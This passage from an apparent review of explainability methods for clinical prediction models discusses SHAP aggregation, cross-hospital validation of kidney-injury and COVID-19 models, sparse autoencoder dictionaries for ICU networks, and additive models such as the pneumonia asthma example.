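where $\Delta$ is the average gap between their importances and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap from one model to the next. If lactate leads blood pressure by 1 point on average and the gap varies by 2 points, 11 models are enough. If the lead is half a point, it takes 44.

The paper also gives a simple test for ties, which divides the average gap by $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. With 25 models, $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$ is 0.4 points, so a lead of 1 point gives 1/0.4 = 2.5. This is above the usual threshold of 1.96, so the analyst can rank lactate first. A lead of half a point gives only 1.25, so the analyst should report a tie. The paper found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, so ties should be common in published bar charts, but these charts hardly ever show any.

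Applying the paper's recipe to networks would take considerable computing time. The recipe uses boosted trees, which usually train quickly, whereas a hospital would have to train 25 networks and explain each one. At the speeds that Fan and colleagues measured, explaining the full mortality population would take 7,500 hours with SHAP and about 70 hours with gradient-weighted attention. Using SHAP on a sample of 1,000 patients would take about 54 hours. Retraining with new seeds also finds only some of the good networks, since a different architecture or a different way of filling gaps could produce others.

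Madhyastha and Jain suggest making training itself more repeatable, which takes less computation. Their method keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and restarts each round from that average. In one of their comparisons, it reduced the average relative entropy between attention weights by about 60%. On the diabetes notes, the standard deviation of one type of network's accuracy fell from 2.26 to 0.25 percentage points, but its average accuracy also fell, from 87.4% to 85.9%. The method makes networks trained from different seeds more similar, but it cannot show that they rely on better evidence than networks trained without it.

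Averaging over networks also makes the explanation less faithful to any one of them. If half of the kidney-injury networks relied heavily on the time of day and the other half ignored it, the average would show moderate reliance, which would be wrong about all of them. The distribution across networks would show two peaks. A doctor who questions an alarm needs an explanation of the network that raised it, not an average over all 25.

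A hospital can avoid this conflict by using all 25 networks at the bedside and averaging their predicted probabilities. Because SHAP is linear, the average of the 25 maps for a patient is exactly the map of the combined model. This requires 25 predictions every hour instead of one. The bar chart has to be computed from the averaged maps, because it uses absolute values, and averaging the 25 separate bar charts can give a different result. If lactate scores +10 points in one network and −10 in another, the average of their two bar charts shows 10 points, although lactate's effect on their combined prediction is zero.

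## Comparisons of the same summary across hospitals

Averaging 25 networks removes much of the random variation from training, but all 25 still learn from one hospital's patients, laboratory codes and staff habits. To find out how much a summary depends on these, researchers have to explain models at several hospitals and compare the results. This evidence is observational, and hospitals differ in many ways at once, so a disagreement between two summaries usually has more than one possible explanation.

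### A kidney-injury model at six health systems

Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, developed a model from the records of 153,821 admissions to one US health system. They tested it at five other systems and then refitted it to each system's own data. The model is an ensemble of decision trees that estimates, on each day of a stay, the risk of kidney injury within the next 48 hours. Its inputs are daily summaries of the record, such as the latest laboratory value, the change since the previous one and the number of days the patient has received a drug.

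All six systems stored their records in the same standard format, but only 1,933 of the first system's 38,920 variables (about 5%) existed at all six. Many of the remaining variables were probably rare codes, but they also included the model's second most important input.

The patients differed too. At the first system 36% were over 65, compared with 60% at one of the others and 21% at another. Kidney injury of any severity occurred in 16% of admissions at the first system and in 10% at the system with the lowest rate.

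For moderate-to-severe injury, which mostly means that creatinine has at least doubled, the model had an AUC of 0.81 on later admissions to the system where it was built. At the other five systems, the unchanged model's AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.80. Refitting generally helped. At one system, it raised the AUC for injury of any severity from 0.71 to 0.83. The local records therefore contained enough information for a good prediction, but the original model could not make full use of it.

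### How a SHAP value became "1.8-fold"

The model's output is the logarithm of the odds of injury, so its SHAP values are in the same units. Song and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples, which are random samples with replacement, and averaged the SHAP values over them for each value of an input. The spread across samples gave a 95% interval. They then converted the averages into odds by exponentiating them. For patients who had received vancomycin, an antibiotic, the average was above 0.6, and $e^{0.6} = 1.8$, so they reported that exposure raised the odds more than 1.8-fold. They made similar statements about other inputs:

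| Finding | Average SHAP value | Reported change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine elevation of more than 0.5 mg/dL | 4 | 54-fold |
| Vancomycin | 0.6 | 1.8-fold |
| Piperacillin-tazobactam, another antibiotic | 0.5 | 1.6-fold |
| Systolic blood pressure falling by more than 5 mmHg an hour | 0.4 | 1.5-fold |
| Chest X-ray | 0.3 | 1.3-fold |
| Body mass index above 40 | 0.25 | 1.3-fold |

SHAP compares each prediction with the average prediction, which includes patients who received vancomycin, so a figure such as "1.8-fold" is easily misread as a comparison between patients with and without the drug. Suppose a model always adds 0.75 to the log odds for vancomycin, and 20% of patients receive it. By the formula for linear models, the score for those patients is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, which gives $e^{0.6}$, or 1.8-fold. The odds with and without the drug differ by a factor of $e^{0.75}$,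 or 2.1.

At a hospital where half the patients receive vancomycin, the same model would give those patients a score of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, or 1.5-fold. A reader comparing the two hospitals would think that the drug mattered less at the second, although the model treats it identically at both. To compare hospitals, an analyst could subtract the average score of unexposed patients from that of exposed patients, which gives 0.75 at each.

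The bootstrap intervals show how much an average varies between samples of patients from one health system, so even a very narrow interval is no evidence about another health system.

### What carried over and what did not

To compare the six fitted models, Song and colleagues ranked each model's inputs by "gain", the total improvement in AUC from tree splits on that input. They then counted how many systems had each input in the top 100. They used SHAP values to compare the direction and size of an input's effect.

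Creatinine, height, body mass index, age, haemoglobin and INR (a measure of blood clotting) were important at all six. Several summaries of blood pressure came next, together with bilirubin, chloride, potassium and phosphate. In the SHAP plots, higher creatinine and higher body mass index were fairly consistently associated with higher predicted risk, though the strength of this association varied.

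Much of creatinine's consistency across hospitals comes from its role in defining the outcome. A rise of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours counts as kidney injury, so a patient whose creatinine has begun to climb is close to meeting the definition at any hospital that uses it. The models also relied on creatinine less than its 54-fold effect suggests. When Song and colleagues removed creatinine and blood urea nitrogen, another kidney marker, the AUC for moderate-to-severe injury at the first system was 0.82, about the same as before.

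Vancomycin was an important input only at the first system because the six systems recorded the drug differently, not because its effect on the kidneys varied. They used different levels of detail, and the specific code the first model relied on was missing from the other five. When that model ran unchanged elsewhere, it received no vancomycin information in the form it had learned to use. Of all the codes for vancomycin solution, only the one at the first system gave a signal strong enough for a model to detect. Someone comparing the six lists of important inputs could wrongly conclude that vancomycin is a risk factor in one region and harmless in the rest of the country.

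Some other disagreements also look like differences in naming. Blood glucose appeared under three codes, for a laboratory test and two kinds of test strip, and each code was important at only one or two systems. Prothrombin time was important at two systems and INR at all six, but laboratories calculate INR from prothrombin time. The vancomycin level in the blood, which staff measure only in patients who receive the drug, was important at two systems. Before comparing rules across hospitals, researchers would have to merge such codes, for instance into "any vancomycin" or "any glucose test".

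Haemoglobin is a more worrying case because its code was the same everywhere. In the models without creatinine and blood urea nitrogen, its association with moderate-to-severe injury had opposite directions at two systems and was not significant at the other four. Song and colleagues traced the reversal to the records, where patients with moderate-to-severe injury had systematically higher haemoglobin at one of the two systems than at the other. A bar chart of importance could show haemoglobin near the top at both systems and give an impression of agreement.

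The effect of age depended on the definition of the outcome. Older patients had a higher predicted risk of injury of any severity, but the predicted risk of moderate-to-severe injury was flat or fell with age at five of the six systems and had no significant relationship with age at the sixth. A rule such as "older patients are at higher risk of kidney injury" would need to specify the stage of injury before anyone could test it elsewhere.

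Some of the disagreement between the six lists may also be ordinary variation from retraining. Researchers could test this by refitting the model many times at each system and checking whether the lists differ more between systems than within them.

Song and colleagues also tried to predict, before a hospital adopts a model, how much accuracy the model will lose there. They measured how far each important input's distribution at the new hospital differs from the original one, gave more weight to more important inputs, and added a penalty for missing inputs. With the 13 most important inputs, the score $x$ had a correlation of 0.95 with the loss of AUC, and they estimated the loss as $-0.018 + 0.344x$. A score of 0.2 would mean a loss of about 0.05, from 0.81 to 0.76.

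That line is based on only five receiving systems, and Song and colleagues chose 13 inputs because that number gave the highest correlation. But when they repeated the analysis with each system as the starting point and with three types of model, the correlation exceeded 0.9 in 16 of 18 cases. A hospital can use the score to tell that a model will probably do badly, but not to confirm that a rule holds, because the score compares only the inputs. If haemoglobin had the same distribution at two hospitals but opposite associations with kidney injury, its contribution to the score would be zero.

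### Markers of severity and effects of treatment

Having had a chest X-ray raised the predicted odds of kidney injury 1.3-fold. Song and colleagues suggest that the X-ray indicates how ill a patient is, since patients with an X-ray had higher odds of admission to intensive care (3.4 times), intubation (3.0 times) and a pneumonia diagnosis (2.7 times).

An invented example shows how this can happen even if X-rays have no effect on the kidneys. Of 1,000 patients, 200 are severely ill and have a 10% risk of kidney injury, while the other 800 have a 2% risk. Staff X-ray 160 patients in each group. Among the 320 patients with an X-ray, about 19 develop kidney injury, or 6%. Among the 680 without one, about 17 do, or 2.5%. A model that doesn't know who is severely ill will correctly predict a higher risk for patients with an X-ray. But if the hospital cancelled every X-ray to protect patients'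 kidneys, the same 36 people would develop the injury, and doctors would miss cases of pneumonia.

The records in the kidney study lacked heart rate and oxygen saturation, two common signs of severe illness, so the model may have relied more on the X-ray as a substitute. If this explanation is right, the effect should shrink at a hospital where the model receives those measurements.

Doctors are unlikely to stop ordering X-rays because of a SHAP plot, but misreading the vancomycin result is more dangerous because the drug can damage the kidneys. Doctors also give it for serious infections, which can damage the kidneys too, so the 1.8-fold figure combines any harm from the drug with the severity of the infection. A doctor who took the whole figure as the effect of the drug might withhold it from a patient who needs it. Estimating the drug's own effect would require a trial, or at least a comparison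 of similar patients with similar infections who received different antibiotics.

The same confusion can arise with much larger numbers. El-Solh, Lawson and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of in-hospital mortality risk prediction models from COVID-19*, studied 1,634 US veterans hospitalized with COVID-19. Of the 478 patients on a ventilator, 288 (60%) died, compared with 16% of the other patients. "If the patient is on a ventilator, the risk of death is high" is a good prediction rule, but it would be very harmful to use it as advice about whether to put patients on ventilators.

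### The three-marker rule for COVID-19

A rule with exact thresholds is easier to test elsewhere than a bar chart. Early in the pandemic, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, published one that uses three blood measurements. Lactic dehydrogenase (LDH) is an enzyme that damaged cells release, and despite its name it is a different measurement from lactate. C-reactive protein is a marker of inflammation, and lymphocytes are a type of white blood cell. Trisotech's *COVID19 Model of Yan for Mortality*, a version of the rule for decision software, gives the order of the questions:

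1. If LDH is at least 365 U/L, predict death.
2. Otherwise, if C-reactive protein is below 41.2 mg/L, predict survival.
3. Otherwise, predict survival if lymphocytes make up more than 14.7% of white blood cells, and death if they don't.

Yan and colleagues trained an ensemble of decision trees, ranked more than 80 inputs by how much the trees used them, and kept the top three because a fourth did not improve the predictions. They then derived this rule by training a single small tree on those three inputs. Because they didn't use per-patient scores, the rule's performance at other hospitals doesn't test the aggregation of SHAP values, but it does show what can happen when a plausible rule from one hospital is used elsewhere.

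In the original data, from 485 patients in the Wuhan region, the rule predicted death with more than 90% accuracy, more than ten days in advance. But the death rate was unusually high: 174 of the 375 patients used to develop the rule died, because the hospital took many of the city's most severe cases. Training also used each patient's last blood sample, a form of right alignment. A threshold that separates dying from recovering patients at the end of a stay may be wrong on the day of admission.

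*Severity and mortality prediction models to triage Indian COVID-19 patients* applied the model to 120 patients in India, where it was 88% accurate for death and 65% accurate for severity. The severity figure is an unfairly harsh test, since Yan and colleagues built the model to predict death. The 88% is hard to compare with the original result without the death rate among the Indian patients. If 12% of them died, predicting survival for everyone would also be 88% accurate, but the same prediction would have been right for only 54% of the Wuhan development data.

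Quanjel, van Holten and colleagues tested the model in the Netherlands in *Replication of a mortality prediction model in Dutch patients with COVID-19*. According to *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality*, the model failed to validate there. *Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19* cites another test, by Dupuis and colleagues, in a paper whose title mentions "limited applicability" in intensive care.

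New thresholds may not solve the problem. The neurofilament study also fitted a new model to the same three markers plus age and sex. The AUC was 0.91 in the patients used for fitting and between 0.80 and 0.88 in a second group, depending on when staff took the sample. In a third group it was 0.60, with a confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.75, which includes the 0.5 expected from random guessing. An interval this wide suggests a small group, so part of the drop could be due to chance.

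The markers have held up better than the rule. *Serum Lactate Dehydrogenase Level One Week after Admission Is the Strongest Predictor* reports that in a Japanese registry, LDH about a week after admission was the strongest laboratory predictor of death, followed by the share of lymphocytes. *Reliable and Interpretable Mortality Prediction With Strong Foresight in COVID-19 Patients*, a study from China and Germany, also produced a decision tree that starts with LDH, but discusses a threshold of 445 U/L instead of 365. A patient with an LDH of 400 is above one threshold and below the other, so the two rules can give different predictions for this patient even though LDH matters most in both.

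El-Solh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested four other COVID-19 models, all from China, on the US veterans. Three of the models used procalcitonin, a blood marker that rises in bacterial infections, with different thresholds:

| Patients used to build the model | AUC in the original patients | AUC in US veterans | Procalcitonin threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,590 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.5 ng/ml |
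| 452 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.15 ng/ml |
| 1,464 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.05 ng/ml |
| 296 | 0.88 | 0.69 | not used |

Procalcitonin was higher among the veterans who died too, with a median of 0.32 ng/ml compared with 0.13 in survivors. But the thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and every model lost much of its accuracy. All four were also poorly calibrated, and one overestimated the risk of death across the whole range of scores.

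Some rules can't be tested at a new hospital because it lacks the data they need. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* considered 144 COVID-19 models for use in low- and middle-income countries and tested four. It excluded 94 because they required inputs, often scans or blood tests, that were unavailable or missing for more than 80% of patients.

### Why agreement with medical knowledge is weak evidence

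Yan and colleagues describe the importance of LDH as "consistent with current medical knowledge", since the enzyme signals tissue damage. That is true and supports the choice of marker, but it doesn't support the threshold of 365, the order of the questions or the claim that three markers are enough, all of which a doctor needs to use the rule.

Papers on models from a single hospital often treat this kind of agreement as a sign that the explanations are sound. Yilmaz Başer, Evran and Cifci (2025), in *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis*, trained a model on 1,000 sepsis patients, 300 of whom died. They write that its SHAP explanations reflect "meaningful clinical signals", such as C-reactive protein and albumin, a blood protein. But they had chosen the inputs partly for their clinical relevance, so almost any ranking of them would have looked meaningful. They also report an AUC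 of 0.94 on MIMIC-III. This is evidence that the model's predictions carry over to a second hospital, but a model trained there could still rank the inputs differently.

In intensive care, a list of a model's most important inputs can easily look plausible by chance, because doctors take most routine measurements knowing that they are related to how ill a patient is. If doctors would accept 80% of a model's inputs as known risk factors, a random selection of five would contain four plausible inputs on average, and all five would be plausible about a third of the time.

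A flaw in the data can even make a list more plausible. In *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on MIMIC-IV to distinguish patients with and without sepsis in 27 groups defined by their other illnesses. Their software did not ensure that all measurements came from before the sepsis admission, so some of the inputs may describe patients who already had sepsis. A model trained on such data could give high scores to the textbook signs of sepsis, and a doctor would find its explanation convincing because it listed those signs, even though they were measured after sepsis had begun. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the problem, present their SHAP rankings as descriptions of the fitted models, and warn against reading them as causes.

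The definition of an outcome can have the same effect. Wang, Bai and Jin (2026), in *Explainable deep-learning models to predict diaphragmatic dysfunction and cognitive stress*, combined data from eight hospitals and tested their network at a ninth. One of the strongest predictors of a weak diaphragm was how much the muscle thickens during a breath, measured by ultrasound. But they defined a weak diaphragm as one that thickens by less than 20% or moves less than 10 mm. If the input and the outcome come from the same examination, the high SHAP value mainly reflects the definition.

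Wang and colleagues also found that diaphragm movement and heart rate variability helped predict delirium, which they call consistent with their hypothesis of a link between lungs and brain. But sicker patients may well have weaker breathing, a less variable heart rate and more delirium, so the result is also consistent with no such link. Using data from eight hospitals makes the finding less dependent on one hospital's practices. However, a ranking that pools the hospitals can't show whether the finding would hold in each one, and opposite effects like those of haemoglobin could disappear in the average. Wang and colleagues could check this with the data they already have by computing the SHAP summaries separately for each hospital.

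An explanation can also pass the plausibility test whatever it shows, if expected findings count as confirmation of the model and unexpected ones as discoveries. In the kidney study, higher creatinine raised the predicted risk, as doctors would expect. It was more surprising that younger patients had a higher risk of severe injury, and Song and colleagues suggested reasons that included car accidents and diseases of the immune system. Their explanation may be right, and they did check the diagnoses at admission, which differed between younger patients with mild and severe injury.

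A model may be of little use even if all its inputs are well-established risk factors. *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults* (Gupta, Marks and colleagues, 2020) tested 22 models on 411 patients with COVID-19 at a London hospital. Many of the models used familiar markers such as age, C-reactive protein and lymphocytes. None was consistently more useful for decisions than oxygen saturation alone for predicting deterioration, or age alone for predicting death, which had an AUC of 0.76.

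Medical knowledge is more useful for finding faults in a model than for confirming that it is right. A mortality model that relied on room numbers would be as suspicious as the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting". To test whether plausible inputs are also evidence in support of a model, researchers could train a second model on the same patients with the outcomes shuffled, so that it learns only noise. If doctors who see both lists of top inputs can't tell which one came from the real model, their approval of the real model's list is not evidence that the list is right.

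## Global descriptions that do not start from per-patient scores

A hospital can also describe a model without scoring any patient's inputs. It can search the network's internal calculations for patterns that recur across patients, or use a model simple enough for people to read its formula. Both approaches avoid the errors of SHAP, LIME or attention weights, but the description can still misrepresent the model, change after retraining or fail at another hospital.

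### How a sparse autoencoder works

A transformer turns each measurement in a patient's record into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The list for a single lactate result might have 128 numbers. A doctor would rarely recognise what any one of them stands for, because the network can spread one pattern over many numbers and use each number for several patterns.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites such a list as a sum of a few patterns from a long dictionary. Researchers have used it mainly to study language models. For a hidden state $h$, it calculates

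$$a_k = \max(0,\; w_k \cdot h + c_k), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_k a_k\, p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the $k$th pattern in the dictionary and $a_k$ is the strength of that pattern in this case. Training adjusts the patterns and weights so that $\hat h$ comes close to $h$ while only a few of the strengths are above zero. The network under study doesn't change.

The limit on active patterns is necessary because the dictionary usually has more patterns than the hidden state has numbers. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, and the dictionary contains the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The state (2, 0) is twice the first pattern, but it is also three times the first plus one each of the other two. The first sum needs one pattern and the second needs three, so training favours the first sum.

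The patterns have no names, so somebody has to look at the patients in whom a pattern is strongest and work out what they have in common. A good reconstruction shows only that the dictionary preserves the hidden state, which may include information that hardly affects the network's prediction.

### A dictionary for intensive-care networks

In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to hospital records. An ordinary sparse autoencoder treats every measurement separately, so it cannot represent a pattern such as creatinine and urea rising together during the second day. Their version, TI-SAE, has 1,280 dictionary entries, each combining a short list of variables with up to four time windows.

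All patients share the variable lists. An entry can draw on five variables to detect its pattern and on three to rebuild the hidden state. The software places the time windows separately for each patient. Each window is a bell curve,

$$g(t) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

with its centre at hour $\mu$ and a width of $\sigma$ hours. If the centre is hour 24 and the width is 3, the window has a weight of 1 at hour 24, 0.61 at hour 27 and 0.01 at hour 33. The same kidney pattern can therefore appear at hour 20 in one patient and at hour 40 in another, which avoids the problem of averaging patients at different stages of illness.

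To rebuild the hidden states, TI-SAE keeps 128 of the 5,120 possible windows for each patient. A separate network, the selector, is meant to find the windows that a prediction depends on. It starts from the 2,560 most active windows and gives them weights that add up to 64. Yeo and colleagues train it so that the selected windows alone reproduce the original prediction, and so that removing them changes the prediction.

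One entry, labelled "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" (low urine output), combines urea, creatinine and urine output. Patients in whom this entry was active had about five times the odds of death of other patients. That figure describes patients' outcomes, so it doesn't show how much the network relies on the entry. To test reliance, Yeo and colleagues removed entries from the reconstructed hidden state. Removing the 26 that the selector ranked highest changed the predicted risk of death by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 10 points for 26 picked at random from the selected entries.

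Some entries are harder to interpret. One for severe acidosis, an excess of acid in the blood, also includes a type of insulin. Diabetic patients may have had worse acidosis, or the combination may be a coincidence in the training data.

### Faithfulness on five networks

Yeo and colleagues tested TI-SAE on two versions of an ordinary transformer, one with extra pretraining, and on three published designs called HyMaTE, BAT and STraTS. The networks predicted death, readmission and long stays from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV records. The main measure was the average comprehensiveness as software removed between 5% and 50% of a patient's measurements, starting with the most important. Removing a measurement meant replacing it with the patient's nearest other value of the same variable, with the variable's median, or with nothing at all. The table gives the average change in the prediction, in percentage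 points, for TI-SAE and for the best competing method:

| Network | Nearest value: TI-SAE / best other | Median: TI-SAE / best other | Deletion: TI-SAE / best other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 8.6 / 6.3 | 9.2 / 10.0 | 19.7 / 19.1 |
| Pretrained transformer | 7.6 / 5.4 | 7.1 / 8.6 | 7.1 / 6.9 |
| HyMaTE | 9.7 / 6.2 | 9.9 / 9.8 | 11.8 / 14.3 |
| BAT | 4.3 / 3.7 | 3.8 / 7.1 | 7.4 / 10.0 |
| STraTS | 1.6 / 7.1 | 1.5 / 10.6 | 6.7 / 25.2 |

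TI-SAE was best on four of the five networks when the replacement was the nearest value. Yeo and colleagues reasonably chose this as their main test because it produces the most realistic records. But TI-SAE led on only one network with medians and two with deletion, and it did not lead in all three tests on any network. The selector's training objective also resembles the test, which gives it an advantage over a method such as Integrated Gradients.

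TI-SAE probably did poorly on STraTS because that network repeatedly averages its hidden states, which makes the lists for different variables more alike. When Yeo and colleagues replaced the averaging step and retrained the network, TI-SAE's score on one task rose from 1.5 to 4.4 points, close to the other methods' scores. So the method depends on how a network stores its information, and a hospital would have to check this before using it.

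Other experiments suggest that the design choices that make the dictionary readable don't make it more faithful. Removing time windows lowered the faithfulness score for death prediction with the ordinary transformer only from 14.9 to 14.5 points. A plain sparse autoencoder reached 15.5 once it had its own selector and extra information about the variables. Removing the training penalty on entries that mix organ systems raised the score to 18.4, but the share of entries with at least two variables from the same organ system fell from 92% to 37%. The network may not organise its information by organ, in which case the tidier dictionary is closer to doctors' categories than to the network's.

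Yeo and colleagues faced a similar choice about which layer of the pretrained transformer to study. One layer gave a score of 21.6 points, but on several tasks the important measurements had almost no relation to a standard measure of organ failure. They chose another layer, where the score was 9.1. This choice makes sense for producing explanations that doctors can use, but it is risky for an audit, because an auditor needs to find out if the network relies on something medically implausible.

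### Labels from a language model

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, wrote a label for each dictionary entry from its main variables, its link with mortality and records of stays in which it was prominent. Four experienced clinicians saw the same information for 30 entries and rated the labels from 1 to 5. Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, and nobody gave a 1. They agreed only modestly on individual labels, and some objected to labels such as "Cardiogenic Shock" where the variables couldn't distinguish types of shock.

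These ratings show that the labels usually fit the clearest examples. An entry might mean something different in patients where it is weaker, and a clinician can't tell from the records whether the network uses it.

Much of TI-SAE's success in a second test also comes from the labels. A language model wrote two explanations for each of 50 predictions, one from TI-SAE's entries and one from Integrated Gradients scores. Clinicians judged which explanation better identified clinical concepts instead of listing abnormal values, and their majority vote favoured TI-SAE 39 times and Integrated Gradients 4 times. On faithfulness to the source analysis, 42 of the 50 comparisons were ties.

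A second language model, acting as judge, preferred TI-SAE's explanations for their concepts by 33 to 15. When Yeo and colleagues removed the labels, the result was 24 to 23. When they kept the labels but had a language model first group each patient's Integrated Gradients scores into concepts, Integrated Gradients won 39 to 11. A fluent summary can therefore make ordinary attribution scores look like clinical reasoning. Yeo and colleagues reply that the labels need examples from many patients, which only a shared dictionary supplies. A shared dictionary helps anyone who wants the same vocabulary for every patient, but it doesn't make the explanations more faithful.

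### Repeating the search and changing the data

To test stability, Yeo and colleagues built the dictionary three times for the same network and matched similar entries. Of the matched pairs, 77% shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with about 1% of random pairs. Agreement on which entries mattered most for a prediction was lower, at 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and random matching gave 0.07.

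All three runs used the same network, so they don't test what happens when a hospital retrains it. Comparing the five different networks comes closer to testing this. Matched entries still had similar variables in 78% to 88% of cases, but agreement on the most important entries was only 0.09 to 0.16, compared with about 0.06 by chance. Most networks seem to contain a group for kidney function, as expected when kidney measurements rise and fall together and training favours entries from one organ system. A claim that networks rely mainly on that group would be much less likely to hold from one network to another.

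To test their description on new patients, Yeo and colleagues applied a network and dictionary built on MIMIC-III to MIMIC-IV admissions from 2014 onwards, so that no patient appeared in both sets. The network's AUC was 0.861 on MIMIC-III and 0.864 on MIMIC-IV, and the dictionary's faithfulness score fell only from 14.9 to 13.0 points. But 440 of the 1,280 entries were never active in the newer records, compared with 26 in the older ones. Both databases come from the same hospital, so the test shows that the description held for some years as conditions there changed. It is weak evidence about a hospital with different drug codes and testing routines, where a kidney-injury model's input for vancomycin could disappear.

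### Additive models and the asthma pattern

With an additive model, nobody has to search for a description, because the model consists of one graph for each input. If $p$ is the predicted probability of death, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d).$$

The function for age might be flat until 50 and then rise. For a yes/no input such as asthma, the graph has two levels. Someone can calculate a prediction by reading one value off each graph and adding them up. Some versions also include a few terms for pairs of inputs, which readers can view as heat maps.

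In the best-known example, from the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could decide whom to admit. One of their programs learned explicit rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana (2017) explains that the pattern was real. People with asthma tended to seek care sooner, and doctors considered them high-risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. As a result, they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide on admission could have sent patients with asthma home without the treatment that kept their risk low.

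The researchers had also trained a neural network on the same data. Caruana assumes that it had learned the asthma pattern too, although nobody could see this in the network. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) later applied additive models to pneumonia risk, and the asthma pattern was visible in a single graph. Similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease were also visible. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team had missed these two in the 1990s because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about them, so the rules had revealed only some of the harmful patterns the network might have learned.

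Whether the asthma graph is a fault depends on what the model is for. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana points out that the original model is right for an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. A doctor deciding on treatment needs to know what would happen without that care. The records can't show this, because finding out would require withholding treatment from people with asthma.

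A readable model lets people change a term they consider dangerous. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes software for this and applies it to a pneumonia model. In that model, the predicted likelihood of death rose by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87, so the editor drew a straight line from 81 to 87. The editor also set the effect of asthma to zero, which gives asthmatic patients an average risk. The paper calls this a conservative edit because one could argue that their risk should be above average.

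### What per-patient scores would have shown

Suppose 10% of patients have asthma and the model lowers their predicted log odds of death by 0.5. By the SHAP formula for additive models, asthma gets a score of −0.45 in patients who have it and +0.05 in everyone else. A doctor who looked at an asthmatic patient's scores could notice the negative value and object. For the other 90% of patients, the only sign of this effect would be the small positive score for not having asthma.

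Asthma's mean absolute score is 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.09. If age had a mean absolute score of 0.6, asthma's bar would be less than a sixth as long as age's, and it would have no sign. A chart of the top ten inputs might leave asthma out, and a reader who saw it there would probably assume it raises the risk.

A dependence plot would show the problem clearly. For an additive model with exact SHAP values, this plot is the model's own graph shifted by a constant. Per-patient scores could therefore have revealed the asthma pattern if someone had plotted them with their signs for the right input. With the neural network, interactions and correlated inputs could also have made the pattern harder to see. The additive model is more practical because its graphs describe the whole model, so a team can check them all without guessing where to look.

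### Readable summaries of intensive-care series

An additive model of the 71-year-old woman's record would need 816 graphs, one for each variable at each hour, which is too many to read easily. A model that produces its own explanations may not solve this problem either. The model in *Self-explaining Hierarchical Model for Intraoperative Time Series* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2022) calculates a separate grid of contributions for each operation, so describing the whole model would again mean aggregating those grids.

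Johnson, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Predictive and Interpretable Timeseries Summaries from ICU Data*, first reduce each series to simple summaries, such as its average, its slope, how often staff measured it and the share of time it spent above a threshold. A logistic regression then gives each summary one coefficient. The software learns the thresholds and the time windows together with the coefficients. A sharp cutoff such as "only the last six hours" gives gradient-based training nothing to work with, so they replace it with a steep but smooth curve,

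$$w_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(t-T+C)/\tau}},$$

where $T$ is the hour of the prediction, $C$ is the length of the window and $\tau$ sets the steepness. With a prediction at hour 24, a six-hour window and $\tau = 0.1$, hour 20 gets a weight of almost exactly 1, hour 18 gets 0.5 and hour 17 gets almost 0. Training can now lengthen or shorten the window in small steps.

Johnson and colleagues tested this on 11,035 patients from MIMIC-III, using the first 24 hours to predict death later in the hospital stay:

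| Model | AUC on new patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, values at hour 24 only | 0.863 |
| Logistic regression, all hourly values | 0.867 |
| Logistic regression, summaries of the full 24 hours | 0.882 |
| Logistic regression, summaries with learned windows | 0.887 |
| Recurrent network | 0.900 |

The network's lead over the best readable model is 0.013, less than its standard error of 0.022 across five splits of the data. The difference could be due to chance, but the results are also consistent with the readable model being one or two points worse.

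More recent networks don't obviously widen the gap. On each database, the five networks of Yeo and colleagues reached AUCs between 0.858 and 0.873 for mortality. Their designs differ widely but perform almost equally well, which suggests that the information in the records limits accuracy more than the architecture does. These AUCs aren't directly comparable with the 0.887, because Johnson and colleagues included only stays of 24 to 72 hours, while the newer study used 48 hours of data. According to AAAS's account, additive models appear to be as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems, but a hospital would still have to train both kinds on its own patients.

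The coefficients mostly look sensible. Older age, a faster heart rate and more hours with oxygen saturation below 92.36% all raise the predicted risk. But consciousness appears in several terms, including its average, its latest value and the number of hours below a score of 6.08, so readers have to combine these terms to work out how much a fall in consciousness affects the predicted risk.

One coefficient is odd. The predicted risk falls when haematocrit, the share of red cells in the blood, is measured more often, even though staff usually test the patients they worry about. Routine checks after surgery might explain this, since 17% of survivors but 4% of those who died had been in the cardiac surgery unit. But the model also receives the type of unit as an input, so this is at best part of the explanation. As with asthma, the readable model makes the pattern easy to notice but doesn't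 show its cause.

### Rules learned directly from events

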